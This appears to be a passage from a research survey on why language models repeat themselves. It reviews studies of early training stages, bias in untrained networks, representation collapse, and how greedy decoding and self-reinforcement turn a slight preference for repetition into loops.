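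Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained language models for a small set of weights that would predict like a bigram model if all the others were set to zero. They kept the weights fixed and trained a mask that switches each one on or off, with a penalty for every weight left on. About 10 million weights were enough for the best match, whatever the size of the model. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, a set containing 0.17% of the weights, not counting token embeddings, produced surprisals that had a correlation of 0.959 with a bigram model's.

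This part of the network was easiest to extract around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. It was still there at the end of training, but more spread out. With half a million weights, the correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the final checkpoint.

A search like this can create a bigram model that wasn't already in the network. With no penalty on size, it reached a correlation of 0.896 even in an untrained network. Removing the selected weights provides better evidence. This badly damaged the fully trained models, while removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. The damaged models repeated a single common token, much as a unigram model would under greedy decoding.

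Michaelov and colleagues conclude that finished models also give common words too much probability relative to their 5-gram probabilities. This would resemble the excess that the hypothesis predicts for repetition, although a common word may not have appeared earlier in the text. The evidence is indirect, however, because many of the word sequences in the test sentences were probably rare or absent in the training text, which makes the 5-gram estimates rough. Word frequency could improve on a rough estimate even if the model fitted human writing perfectly. A direct test would compare the probability that the models give to common words with how often those words come next.

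### Patterns among distant tokens

An n-gram covers only neighbouring tokens. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studies many-body interactions, in which several tokens anywhere in the text jointly affect each other's probability. In a three-body interaction, for example, "not" and "bad" together can make "enjoyed" more likely later in a review, although neither would do so alone.

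To separate interactions by the number of tokens involved, the researchers built transformers in which the number of layers limits how many tokens can interact. A network with n layers can capture interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, so the limits for two, four and six layers are 3, 9 and 33 tokens. They trained these networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to generate imitations that contained only interactions up to each limit. They then trained ordinary transformers on the real stories and tested them on the imitations throughout training.

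A BERT-like network's loss on the three-body imitation hardly changed after 10,000 steps. Its loss on the nine-body imitation improved until about step 30,000, and its loss on the 33-body imitation was still falling at step 100,000. A small GPT-type network, trained to predict the next token, showed the same order. Its loss on the low-order imitations levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the others kept falling. The imitations are imperfect, because Rende and colleagues made them by repeatedly altering real sentences and could not rule out leftover correlations.

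They also trained one of their special networks on artificial data with only four-body interactions. The loss plateaued at the lowest value possible using pairs of tokens, then at the lowest value possible using triples, before the network learned the full pattern. These plateaus resemble those in the theories of Saxe and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

### Simple rules in artificial languages

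Learning shorter n-grams first fits simplicity bias, but it also fits the objection by Biderman and colleagues that networks just learn the most common patterns first. A short pattern is always at least as common as any longer pattern that contains it. Frequency clearly has a large effect, since in Chang and Bergen's experiment on word learning, it explained more than 90% of the variation in how early a network learned a word, compared with about 1% in children.

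Artificial languages allow a better comparison. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. In these strings, all the a's come before the b's, and there are equal numbers of each. Every training example follows both rules, so neither rule is more common than the other in the obvious sense.

The researchers tracked the probability that the network gave to each eight-letter string of a's and b's. At the start, the network spread the probability roughly evenly. Partway through training, it favoured strings with the a's first, whether or not they had equal numbers of a's and b's. It later concentrated on aaaabbbb, the only string of that length that follows both rules. The network learned the order rule first even though that rule is harder to satisfy by chance. Of the 256 possible strings, only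 9 have all their a's before their b's, while 70 have equal numbers of each.

Mészáros and colleagues argue informally that networks learned the order rule first because a shorter program can generate strings that obey it. The result also fits the n-gram order, since a network can avoid writing an a after a b by looking only at the last letter, but has to keep track of the whole string to match the number of a's and b's. The result doesn't rule out the frequency explanation, because each separate case of the matching rule, such as stopping after aabb, is rarer than the pair "bb".

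The order rule was also more robust than the rule that the numbers of a's and b's must match. The researchers gave the trained transformer prompts that already had a b before an a, so the full string could no longer follow the order rule. The transformer's continuations still always put a's before b's, but they made the totals equal only 66% of the time.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found that transformers learn "global" patterns first and "local" ones last, which looks like the opposite of the n-gram order. Their artificial language has four categories of 40 tokens each, M, N, P and Q, which always appear in that order. P and Q each split into two halves of 20 tokens, and each half splits into two groups of 10. A token from a given group of P is always followed by one from the matching group of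 Q. An extra token at the beginning or end of each string stops the network from relying on fixed positions.

After 24,000 steps, the network's internal vectors separated P from Q but showed no divisions within either. The halves appeared by step 69,000 and the groups of ten by step 134,000. The predictions of 100 separately trained networks followed the same order. In one example from step 15,000, the network's 40 most probable tokens after a P were the 40 Q tokens, but the ten that followed that P in training were mixed with the thirty that never did.

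This doesn't conflict with the n-gram order, because "global" here means a broad category, not a long stretch of context. The P token directly before a Q reveals its category, half and group, so a bigram model could learn all three levels. A network can begin with both short contexts and broad categories, since how far back it looks, the subject of the n-gram studies, is separate from how finely it distinguishes the tokens it sees, which Wang and colleagues studied. They also rearranged M, N and P, so that in some versions the P token was no longer next to the Q, and again found that networks learned broad categories first.

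They go too far, though, in ruling out that a language model could learn to assemble pieces of words before it learns grammar. In their language, every token in a group of P is equally likely to come before every token in the matching group of Q, so a network has no especially common pairs to learn early, like "New York" or two halves of a rare word. The networks also had only one layer and four numbers to represent each token, which may have made them unusually slow to learn fine distinctions.

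### What a model stopped at each stage would write

If training stopped at a pure unigram stage, a model using greedy decoding would write the same token forever, because its probabilities would be the same at every step. Choshen and colleagues note that very early models do often repeat one word, such as "the". The next section describes experiments that measured repetition in early checkpoints.

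A bigram model does slightly better. Take a language with only four words, where the next word depends on the current one as follows:

| Current word | Next: then | Next: the | Next: dog | Next: saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| then | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.70** | 0.25 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.55** |
| saw | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In a long text with these probabilities, "dog" is the most common word, at about 30%. A unigram model trained on that text would write "dog dog dog dog". A bigram model that starts with "then" would write "then the dog saw the dog saw the dog saw" and keep repeating "the dog saw" forever.

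Like the perfect model of the biased coin, this bigram model loops under greedy decoding even though it matches its text exactly. It gives each word at most a 10% chance of following itself. With pure sampling, the chance of going around the loop once from "the" is 0.70 × 0.55 × 0.50, or about 19%, and the chance of three times in a row is below 1%. A loop from an undertrained model may therefore come from a short memory and greedy decoding rather than from any tendency to copy. Vera Zúñiga's study of 17 real models, described later, examines similar maps based on two tokens.

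The same thing must happen to any model that sees only the last k tokens. Call those k tokens the model's state, and let |V| be the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

1. Under greedy decoding, the state completely determines the next token, as long as the decoder breaks ties in a fixed way.
2. The new token and the k − 1 tokens before it form the next state, so each state also determines the state that follows.
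3. There are only |V|ᵏ possible states. After |V|ᵏ steps, the model has been in |V|ᵏ + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state has occurred twice.
4. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again, and the output cycles from then on.

The model can avoid a cycle only by generating a token that ends the text. In the four-word example, k is 1 and |V| is 4, so the model has to enter a cycle within four steps.

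This limit is often far too high to be informative. A repeat usually comes sooner. If each state led to a randomly chosen next state, the average wait for the first repeat would be about √(π|V|ᵏ/2) steps, by the same reasoning that makes shared birthdays common in small groups. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the numbers are:

| Tokens the model can see | Upper limit on steps | Average wait with random transitions |
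|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 280 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 63,000 |
| 5 | 3 × 10²³ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | 10²³⁵⁰ |

Real transitions are far from random. Many contexts lead to the same few common words, so real n-gram models should cycle sooner than the last column suggests. But with a context of 1,000 tokens, the proof allows a model to write for longer than anyone could wait before it cycles. The proof doesn't apply while the whole text still fits in the context, because the context grows at every step and so never repeats exactly. Holtzman and colleagues found GPT-2 looping in passages of at most 200 generated tokens, well within that model's context.

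A long-context model can still get stuck in the same way if distant text has too little influence on its predictions. Suppose that, based on the last few tokens alone, a model would give a probability of 0.5 to the token that continues a loop and 0.2 to the best alternative. To break the loop, the rest of the context would have to shift the odds in favour of the alternative by a factor of more than 2.5. If the earlier text consists of copies of the same phrase, it may shift the odds towards the loop instead.

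## Do language models repeat themselves before they have learned much else?

Language models go through a highly repetitive stage within their first few hundred training steps, and some transformers slightly favour repetitive sequences even before training. This fits the hypothesis that repetition is a simple pattern that networks learn early. But much of the evidence on early training is hard to interpret, because the usual measures don't distinguish copying from always predicting a common word.

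### Untrained networks

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether untrained versions of GPT-2 write random text, as their random weights might suggest. The researchers allowed only two tokens, 0 and 1, and defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The sequence 0000000000 has a complexity of 1, and 0101010101 a complexity of 2.

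Researchers generated a million sequences of ten binary tokens, each from a network with fresh random weights, and counted how often each of the 1,024 possible sequences appeared. Simple sequences were much more common than they would be with fair coin tosses, and frequency fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The untrained networks also predicted the next token of simple sequences more often than chance. Their predictions were worse than chance on complex sequences, since the average accuracy over all 1,024 has to be 50%.

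In a second experiment, Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each of several models:

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 Base | 98.00 |
| Untrained GPT-2 Large | 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2 Base | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2 Large | 46.34 |

The untrained networks differ from pure chance by less than 0.4%, though the large sample makes the difference statistically certain. Training reduced complexity by 38% to 53%. The measure may understate the effect in untrained networks because it detects only exact repetition. For example, a sequence of 99 zeros followed by a one has a complexity of 100, the highest possible.

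These networks may produce the simplest sequences more often just because they favor one token, without copying earlier ones. Suppose that a network's random weights give one of the two tokens a probability of 0.6 at every step, whatever came before. It will produce ten identical tokens with a probability of 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%, three times the 0.2% expected from a fair coin. The same preference makes alternating sequences such as 0101010101 slightly less common, so their frequency would be a better test of whether an untrained network does more than favor one token.

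In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) changed parts of an untrained GPT-2 to see which ones make its output simple. They gave each network one random token, generated 100 more with greedy decoding, and measured the average Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences. The algorithm builds a dictionary of phrases from the sequence, and a small dictionary means low complexity. In one common version, each new phrase is the shortest one not already in the dictionary. A hundred copies of one token then give only 13 phrases (one copy, two copies, three copies and so on), while a hundred different tokens give 100.

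The standard GPT-2 produced relatively simple sequences, but their complexity depended strongly on the activation function. GPT-2 normally uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Switching to ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh, sine and SELU made them more complex. Increasing the scale factor in layer normalisation, the operation that brings a network's internal vectors to a standard size, also made them more complex. Adding layers magnified the differences between activation functions.

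These networks were untrained, so the order of learning can't explain any of these results. The preference comes from the architecture, and researchers can raise or lower it by replacing a component. Teney and colleagues also built a network that had no preference for slowly varying functions, by making it add up waves of all frequencies with random strengths. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless at generalising.

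An architecture's preference can also affect what training produces. Teney and colleagues trained small networks to classify lists of integers by the remainder of their sum, using three versions of the task in which the label changed at different rates as the input changed. ReLU networks could fit the training data in every version, but they generalised only in the one where the label changed most slowly. Some networks with other activation functions generalised in all three after the researchers tuned the scale of the activation function's inputs. So a bias in the finished network doesn't have to come from the order in which it learned things.

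### Why random weights favour certain tokens

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that untrained networks with full vocabularies consistently predict certain tokens more often than others. They gave untrained transformers random sequences of tokens and recorded the most probable next token for each. A GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token for up to 10.2% of the sequences, although its vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. The most frequently predicted token changed when the network was given a different set of random weights.

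The preference starts in the feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each position separately. Take two unrelated vectors whose entries come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is close to zero because positive and negative products cancel. ReLU removes the negative entries, so the products no longer cancel. The average entry is now 1/√(2π) and the average squared entry is 1/2, which gives

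cosine similarity = (1/√(2π))² ÷ (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

With tanh, whose outputs are symmetric around zero, the similarity stays near zero. This fits the finding by Teney and colleagues that tanh makes the output of an untrained GPT-2 more complex.

Attention then strengthens the effect. In an untrained network, each position attends almost equally to all the positions before it, so attention roughly averages their vectors. Averaging preserves what the vectors have in common and shrinks what is particular to each one. If a share 1/π of their squared length is common to all of them, averaging T vectors divides the remaining share by T:

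cosine similarity = (1/π) ÷ (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T/(T + π − 1)

With 128 positions, the similarity is 0.98. Li, Tong and colleagues measured the same value in a simplified network, but it was 0.49 when they put a second ReLU layer after the first instead of attention.

In a complete 12-layer network, the average similarity between the final vectors for different inputs was 0.46. This was lower than in the simplified network partly because a real transformer adds each layer's input to its output, which preserves some of the differences. The similarity was 0.25 with only the feed-forward layers and almost zero with only attention. When the final vectors for most inputs lean in the same direction, the tokens whose output weights happen to point that way get high logits whatever the input.

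The preference is much weaker in some architectures. Li, Tong and colleagues describe it as robust across designs, but a small LLaMA-style network made its most common prediction for less than 0.1% of inputs, only slightly more than chance. After one pass of training on web text, the original preferences of a GPT-2-style network were still detectable, although the correlation was small. The remaining preference can help identify which random weights a model started from, but it is too weak to be a likely cause of loops in finished models.

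### What Guan and Huang's training curves show

Guan and Huang based their explanation of repetition on an experiment in which they trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Training ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They kept the sample small so that the network would overfit and they could see how repetition changes as the fit becomes closer.

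Guan and Huang recorded the network's most probable next token at each position in human-written test sequences and called it repetitive if it had occurred earlier in the sequence. Early in training, about 90% of predictions were repetitive, and the figure was similar when the context was the network's own output. With more training, the network predicted more new tokens at positions where the real next token was new. Throughout training, it almost always predicted a repeat where the real token was a repeat, and its accuracy improved faster at those positions. Guan and Huang concluded that the network first learns to copy tokens from its input.

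The 90% figure doesn't support this conclusion, because common words are nearly always somewhere in the context already. Consider a word that makes up 5% of a text, roughly the frequency of "the" in English. If its occurrences are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in a 100-token context is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Averaging over every position in a 512-token sequence gives the score that a network would get in Guan and Huang's test if it predicted the same word everywhere:

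| Frequency of the word it always predicts | Chance that a 100-token context contains it | Predictions counted as repetitive in a 512-token sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 96% |
| 2% | 87% | 90% |
| 1% | 63% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 22% |

Always predicting a single word with a frequency of 2% is enough to reach 90%. The n-gram studies found that language models go through an early stage in which they predict mostly by word frequency, so this probably explains the start of Guan and Huang's curves.

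Word frequency can also explain why accuracy improved faster on repeated tokens. By the same calculation, a word with a frequency of 5% is almost always a repeat after the first 100 tokens, while one with a frequency of 0.01% is a repeat only 1% of the time. The repeated positions are therefore full of common words, and a network learning word frequencies will get those right first.

The loss on held-out text began to rise at about step 1,500, when developers would normally stop training. At that point, the network still predicted many more repeats than the human text contained. By the end of training, the repetition rate of its generated text was much closer to the human rate, but the text no longer followed sensibly from the prompt because the network had memorised its 1,000 training sequences.

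This is consistent with the hypothesis that models repeat too much when they fit their data imperfectly. But the count includes only the most probable token at each position, and even a perfect model's top predictions can contain more repeats than human writing does, as in the biased coin example. The excess could also still come from common words.

Rare words would provide a cleaner test. Suppose a surname makes up one in 100,000 tokens. A network that has learned only word frequencies gives it the same tiny probability whether or not it has just appeared, whereas a network that copies gives it a much higher probability after the first mention. Researchers could measure this increase at each checkpoint to see when copying begins, and compare it with how often human writers mention such a name again to see whether the network overestimates how likely repetition is.

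### Repetition in a task without common words

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied early repetition in an arithmetic task where no token is much more common than the others. Each input is a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 16, followed by a separator. The first output is a copy of the first input, and every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, reduced to its remainder after division by 17:

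y₁ = x₁, and yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17 for i ≥ 2

If the list starts 3, 9, 12, 5, the correct output starts 3, 12, 4, 0. After the first position, the answer is 0 in 6.25% of cases and each of the other 16 values in 5.86%. Neighbouring answers are equal in only about 5.8% of cases, because this usually requires the inputs on either side of a number to be the same.

The network was a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It used linear attention, which leaves out softmax, because earlier work suggested that softmax can slow learning by making gradients vanish. Every training step used 256 new examples, so the network could not memorise them. Gopalani and Hu generated its answers with greedy decoding and measured repetition as the share of neighbouring pairs of output tokens that were identical.

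This share was small before training but rose within roughly 50 steps to about 0.8, about 14 times the rate in the correct answers. By then the network had learned to copy the first number correctly but did badly on the rest. Its loss then plateaued before dropping suddenly as it learned the sums, and the repetition declined. The same pattern appeared in networks with more layers or heads, with ordinary softmax attention, and with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

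The network can't have picked up this much repetition by imitating its training data, but it may have given repetition very little extra probability. If it had learned only the overall frequencies of the later outputs, it would give 0 a probability of 6.25% at each position and every other number 5.86%. That small difference would be enough for greedy decoding to output only zeros. Gopalani and Hu measured repetition in the greedy output, so their result shows that the network's top choices were nearly the same across positions, but not how strongly the network favoured them.

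### Representation collapse

As the network's output became repetitive, its internal vectors for different output positions became nearly parallel, a state called representation collapse. Gopalani and Hu measured the cosine similarity between these vectors, leaving out the first position. Early in training, the average rose to about 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees.

Parallel vectors lead to repeated tokens because the last layer computes each token's logit mainly as the dot product of the position's vector and that token's weights. Identical vectors produce identical logits, so greedy decoding picks the same token at both positions. At a similarity of 0.95, the choices can still differ when two tokens have nearly equal logits.

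Collapse also limits what a network can predict. A completely collapsed network has identical vectors at every position in every text, so it must predict the same token probabilities everywhere. Its loss is lowest when these match the overall token frequencies, which means it can do no better than a unigram model. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) proves this limit and tests it in post-norm transformers, an older design that applies normalisation after adding a layer's input to its output. Three training runs with different learning rates all collapsed, and their loss then stayed close to the unigram level.

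In Gopalani and Hu's network, the collapse arose in the attention layer. The vectors leaving that layer soon became parallel and also grew much longer, although the vectors entering it didn't become parallel. To solve the task, attention has to select the right input numbers for each output. The researchers tracked the share of total attention that fell on those inputs. It began to rise during the plateau, while the loss was barely falling, and ended near 0.8.

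They then changed the network's attention during training. When they multiplied the attention to the correct inputs by 10 from the first step, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6, and the network repeated less and learned the task sooner. When they started the same change at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped immediately. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 instead made the collapse and the repetition last longer and slowed learning.

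In another experiment, they copied parts of a fully trained network into a new one and trained only the rest:

| Parts taken from the trained network | Result |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and the weights that decide where to attend | Fast learning, similarity up to about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | Slightly faster learning, similarity up to about 0.15 |
| Feed-forward layer | Plateau, repetition and collapse still occur |
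| Embeddings and output layer | Plateau, repetition and collapse still occur |

These experiments show that slow learning of attention makes both the collapse and the repetition persist, but not that the collapse slows learning in turn. A network that already attends to the right inputs has solved much of the task, so any symptom of not having solved it would disappear sooner. Gopalani and Hu leave open why the degenerate state arises and why networks are slow to learn attention.

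### Tasks with no repeats or nothing but repeats

In a variant called prefix sum, each output is the sum of all the inputs so far, again modulo 17. Because no input is zero, neighbouring outputs in a correct answer are never equal. The share of equal neighbours in the network's answers never rose significantly during training. The vectors still became similar, with an average similarity of about 0.8, and the network used only a few different tokens in each answer.

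Gopalani and Hu measured this lack of variety with entropy:

H = Σᵥ pᵥ log(1/pᵥ)

where pᵥ is the share of the answer made up of token v. An answer that consists of one token has an entropy of 0. One that alternates between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and 16 different tokens give 2.77. The entropy of the network's answers fell far below that of the correct ones early in training.

They regard this as another form of repetition bias. The result also shows that the form depends on the data, since the network avoided immediate repeats when its training data had none. A bigram model would do the same. In prefix sum, the previous output rules out one value for the next and leaves the other 16 equally likely. A network that has learned only this rule has almost no basis for choosing among the 16, and greedy decoding can make it cycle through a few values, as it did with "the dog saw" in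 the four-word language.

Gopalani and Hu also tried a task in which every output is a copy of the first input. The loss fell without a noticeable plateau, and a single training step raised the average similarity of the vectors to about 0.5. Early on, more than 90% of the tokens in each answer matched the answer's first token, even though that token was often wrong. So the network learned to repeat a token before it learned which token was correct. Versions in which the output changed once or three times within the answer gave similar results.

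They suggest that networks repeat early because repetitive sequences are easy to learn. The experiment does show that these sequences are easy to learn, but all its training answers were repetitive, so we can't tell whether the networks repeated early because repetition is simple or because it was frequent in training. The arithmetic task with few repeats is better evidence on whether simplicity is the cause.

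A network may also write the same token regardless of the input before it learns to copy from the context. In a task that asks the network to rearrange a list into a given order, immediate repetition had already fallen by step 100. The network reached a partial solution only after that, writing the right tokens in the wrong order, which required taking tokens from the context. Copying the first number in the original task was much easier, and the network learned it almost at once. "Repetition" therefore covers several patterns, which networks learn at different times.

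### The first steps of real language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same effects in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. They gave each checkpoint 100 school science questions, let it generate eight tokens per question and compared the vectors used to predict those tokens. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 in every model within a few steps. With greedy decoding, many answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break.

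The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, is from step 150 and had an average similarity of about 0.93. By step 600, the average had fallen to about 0.43. In both model families, the similarities were about the same when the researchers sampled tokens at random instead of decoding greedily, so greedy decoding doesn't cause the collapse. They compared only the vectors, so this result doesn't show how much the sampled text repeats.

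A network that had learned only token frequencies might repeat line breaks, because they are very common tokens. Pythia's unigram stage also came within the first few hundred steps. This, together with the limit on what a collapsed network can predict, makes the unigram stage the simplest explanation for most of the early repetition. That explanation would still support simplicity bias in a broad sense, because ignoring the context is simpler than using it, but it gives much less support to the claim that models learn to *copy* before they learn other things.

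Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Pythia and OLMo-2 models for longer, using a different measure. They collected the final vectors for thousands of texts and calculated their effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, then

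effective rank = exp(− Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank is 4 when four directions hold equal shares of the variation, but only about 1.2 when one direction holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each.

The effective rank fell quickly during warmup, the first part of training, when developers gradually raise the learning rate. Li, Agrawal and colleagues report that early checkpoints produced repetitive text unrelated to the prompt. The effective rank then grew, typically by a factor of two or three, while the models' predictions matched the n-grams in their training data more closely. Later it fell again, as the models got better at using context and answering factual questions. Low effective rank therefore doesn't always go with repetitive text.

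They also reproduced the three phases in a small linear network trained with cross-entropy. Gradient descent learned the vectors for common tokens before those for rare ones, which again suggests that frequency is a cause. In their controls, making all the tokens equally common removed the final contraction, and so did giving the network as many internal dimensions as tokens. But neither control shows that unequal token frequencies cause the collapse at the start, and in Gopalani and Hu's arithmetic task the collapse occurred with nearly equal frequencies.

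### Does repetition begin before training or after it?

Goldblum et al. and Teney et al. found a preference for simple sequences in untrained networks. Gopalani and Hu found little repetition before training and concluded that gradient descent produces the repetition. The experiments used different networks and measured different things, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

Depth is probably the most important difference. Gopalani and Hu's main network had one layer, while the smallest GPT-2 has 12. In the simplified theory of Li, Tong and colleagues, passing random vectors through L attention layers, each of which averages over earlier positions, makes vectors within the same sequence more alike. For a sequence of T tokens, their expected similarity is about

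1 − (1/L²)(1 − 1/T)

For long sequences, the formula gives 0.89 after three layers and 0.99 after 12. It leaves out the connections that add each layer's input to its output, so real transformers collapse less. Gopalani and Hu distinguish their result from earlier work that found collapse in deep softmax transformers before training. They measured 0.4 to 0.65 in untrained Pythia models, which indicates partial collapse.

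The measures of repetition also differ. Lempel-Ziv complexity is low for any sequence with a recurring pattern, while Gopalani and Hu's main measure counts only identical neighbouring tokens. The sequence ABABAB has low complexity but no identical neighbours. With two possible tokens, as in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, half of all neighbouring pairs are identical by chance.

A preference can exist before training and still be small. The shift from 98.36 to 98.00 in Goldblum and colleagues' longer sequences is tiny compared with the rise in equal neighbours to 0.8 after 50 steps of training. Most plausibly, architecture gives some untrained transformers a mild preference for certain tokens, and the first training steps produce a much stronger repetition that fades as attention develops. In a one-layer network, training can produce this repetition where there was almost none before.

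Researchers could measure how much each cause contributes by training deep transformers that differ only in their activation function, then measuring repetition in the same way on the same prompts at step 0 and at every early checkpoint. A tanh network should start with much less of the architectural preference than a GELU network. If both became equally repetitive after 50 steps, the preference present before training would matter little. If the tanh network repeated much less, the architecture would explain part of what looks like an effect of learning order.

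## How does a preference for repetition become an endless loop?

A slight preference for repetition becomes a loop when greedy decoding picks the repeated token at every step and each repetition makes the next one more probable.

### How decoding magnifies a preference

Suppose a model has just written a ten-token sentence and, at each step, assigns a probability of 0.9 to the token that would repeat it. Pure sampling repeats the whole sentence about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and repeats it three times in a row about 4% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it repeats the sentence every time.

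If the remaining 0.1 belongs to a single other token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the repeated token's probability to 0.988. The chance of repeating the sentence then rises from 35% to 88%.

Sampling offers little protection once the model is nearly certain:

| Probability of each repeated token | Chance of repeating the sentence | Average number of further repeats when sampling |
|---|---|---|
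| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 99 |

*A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (Riley and Chiang, 2022) examines whether excess repetition affects everything a model might write or only its most probable outputs. Riley and Chiang trained transformers to translate transcripts of TED talks from German and Chinese into English, but cut each source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length. At 100%, the task is ordinary translation, while at 0% the model has to write an English sentence without any source text. The architecture, the number of weights and the English text stay the same, so any change in repetition must come from how tightly the source constrains the output.

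When models were given the full source text, greedy decoding and beam search repeated n-grams about as often as the human translations did. Repetition increased as models were given less of the source. For a sentence about a child born in New Delhi, a model given only the first tenth of the source wrote "a child" eight times in a row, separated by commas.

Riley and Chiang then drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence. The samples repeated n-grams almost exactly as often as the human translations did, no matter how little of the source the model saw. This is evidence against the claim that models give repetition too much probability, since a general excess should show up in random samples too. But it doesn't rule out an excess. Holtzman and colleagues found that pure sampling from GPT-2 picks too many improbable words, and such words could offset extra repetition elsewhere. Riley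 and Chiang's outputs were also single sentences, too short to show a model repeating whole sentences.

Riley and Chiang tested whether repetition comes from the model's uncertainty, which increases when sources are shorter. They trained with label smoothing, which mixes a little of every token into the target and so spreads the model's probabilities more widely. It had almost no effect on repetition. They suggest that the models don't respond enough to context. They point out that a unigram model, which ignores context, also loops under greedy decoding and writes ungrammatical text when sampled.

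### Self-reinforcement

The ten-token calculation assumed that the probabilities stay at 0.9. In real models they rise with each repetition, an effect called self-reinforcement. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured it in a transformer with 750 million weights that they had trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words.

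They took a sentence, repeated it up to 100 times and fed the result to the model. At each repetition, they recorded the probability of every token in the sentence. For "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and calculated three things:

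- the average probability of the sentence's tokens
- the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy
- the share that were both more probable than before and the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them

After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable in all three groups. All three measures kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. The rise was faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, so greedy decoding tends to produce the sentences most likely to repeat in a loop. In one example, the model began an article about a lunar crater sensibly, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

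Self-reinforcement is surprising because people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Such repeats make up 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103. If its sentences average 25 words, that is about 800 repeats, and long runs must be rarer. The model therefore had very little text from which to learn that a sentence repeated fifty times will appear again.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut instead. Names and set phrases recur throughout an article, so when the last few words match an earlier passage, copying the word that came next in that passage is often right. The model then applies the same rule to whole sentences. The random strings support this explanation, since the model can't have learned to expect any of them from its training data.

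Self-reinforcement doesn't prove that the model overrates repetition, however. The 0.02% figure covers all sentences, while the model's prediction depends on what it has just read. Imagine a collection in which one document in 10,000 is a chant or a corrupted file, where each sentence repeats the previous one with a probability of 0.95. In all the other documents, that probability is 0.0001. Overall, about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before, as in Wikitext-103. A perfect model of this collection would give the following probabilities:

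| Repeats so far | Probability that the sentence comes again |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 95% |

In the perfect model, repetition reinforces itself up to a ceiling. Each repeat makes another more likely, because it is evidence that the document is one of the repetitive ones. Greedy decoding can distort even this model's predictions, because any repeat it produces counts as evidence about the document, although the model generated that repeat itself.

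The increase in probability after a single copy looks more like an error, but Xu and colleagues averaged it over every position in the sentence. That average includes positions such as the one after "I love oranges. I love", where the second sentence has already begun like the first and a human writer might well be repeating it on purpose. The sentence's first token would be a better test, because that is where a writer decides whether to start the same sentence again. Researchers could compare the probability the model gives that token with how often people start the same sentence again.

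### What distant context contributes

The bigram model that repeated "the dog saw" forever shows that a short memory can cause loops without self-reinforcement. The rise that Xu and colleagues measured shows that their transformer also used the earlier copies, so a short memory alone does not explain its loops.

To test what a model gains from distant text, Guan and Huang fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, then measured its perplexity on held-out articles while varying how many preceding tokens it was given. They separated tokens that had occurred in the previous 250 tokens from those that had not. Perplexity improved until the context reached about 160 tokens for the repeated tokens, but only until about 50 for the new ones. The pattern was similar in text the model had generated itself.

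Part of this difference follows from the definition of a repeated token. If a name last appeared 120 tokens ago, a 160-token context includes it but a 50-token context does not. A new token has no earlier occurrence for a longer context to include. Even so, the result suggests that text more than 50 tokens back helped this model predict repeated tokens but hardly helped it predict new ones.

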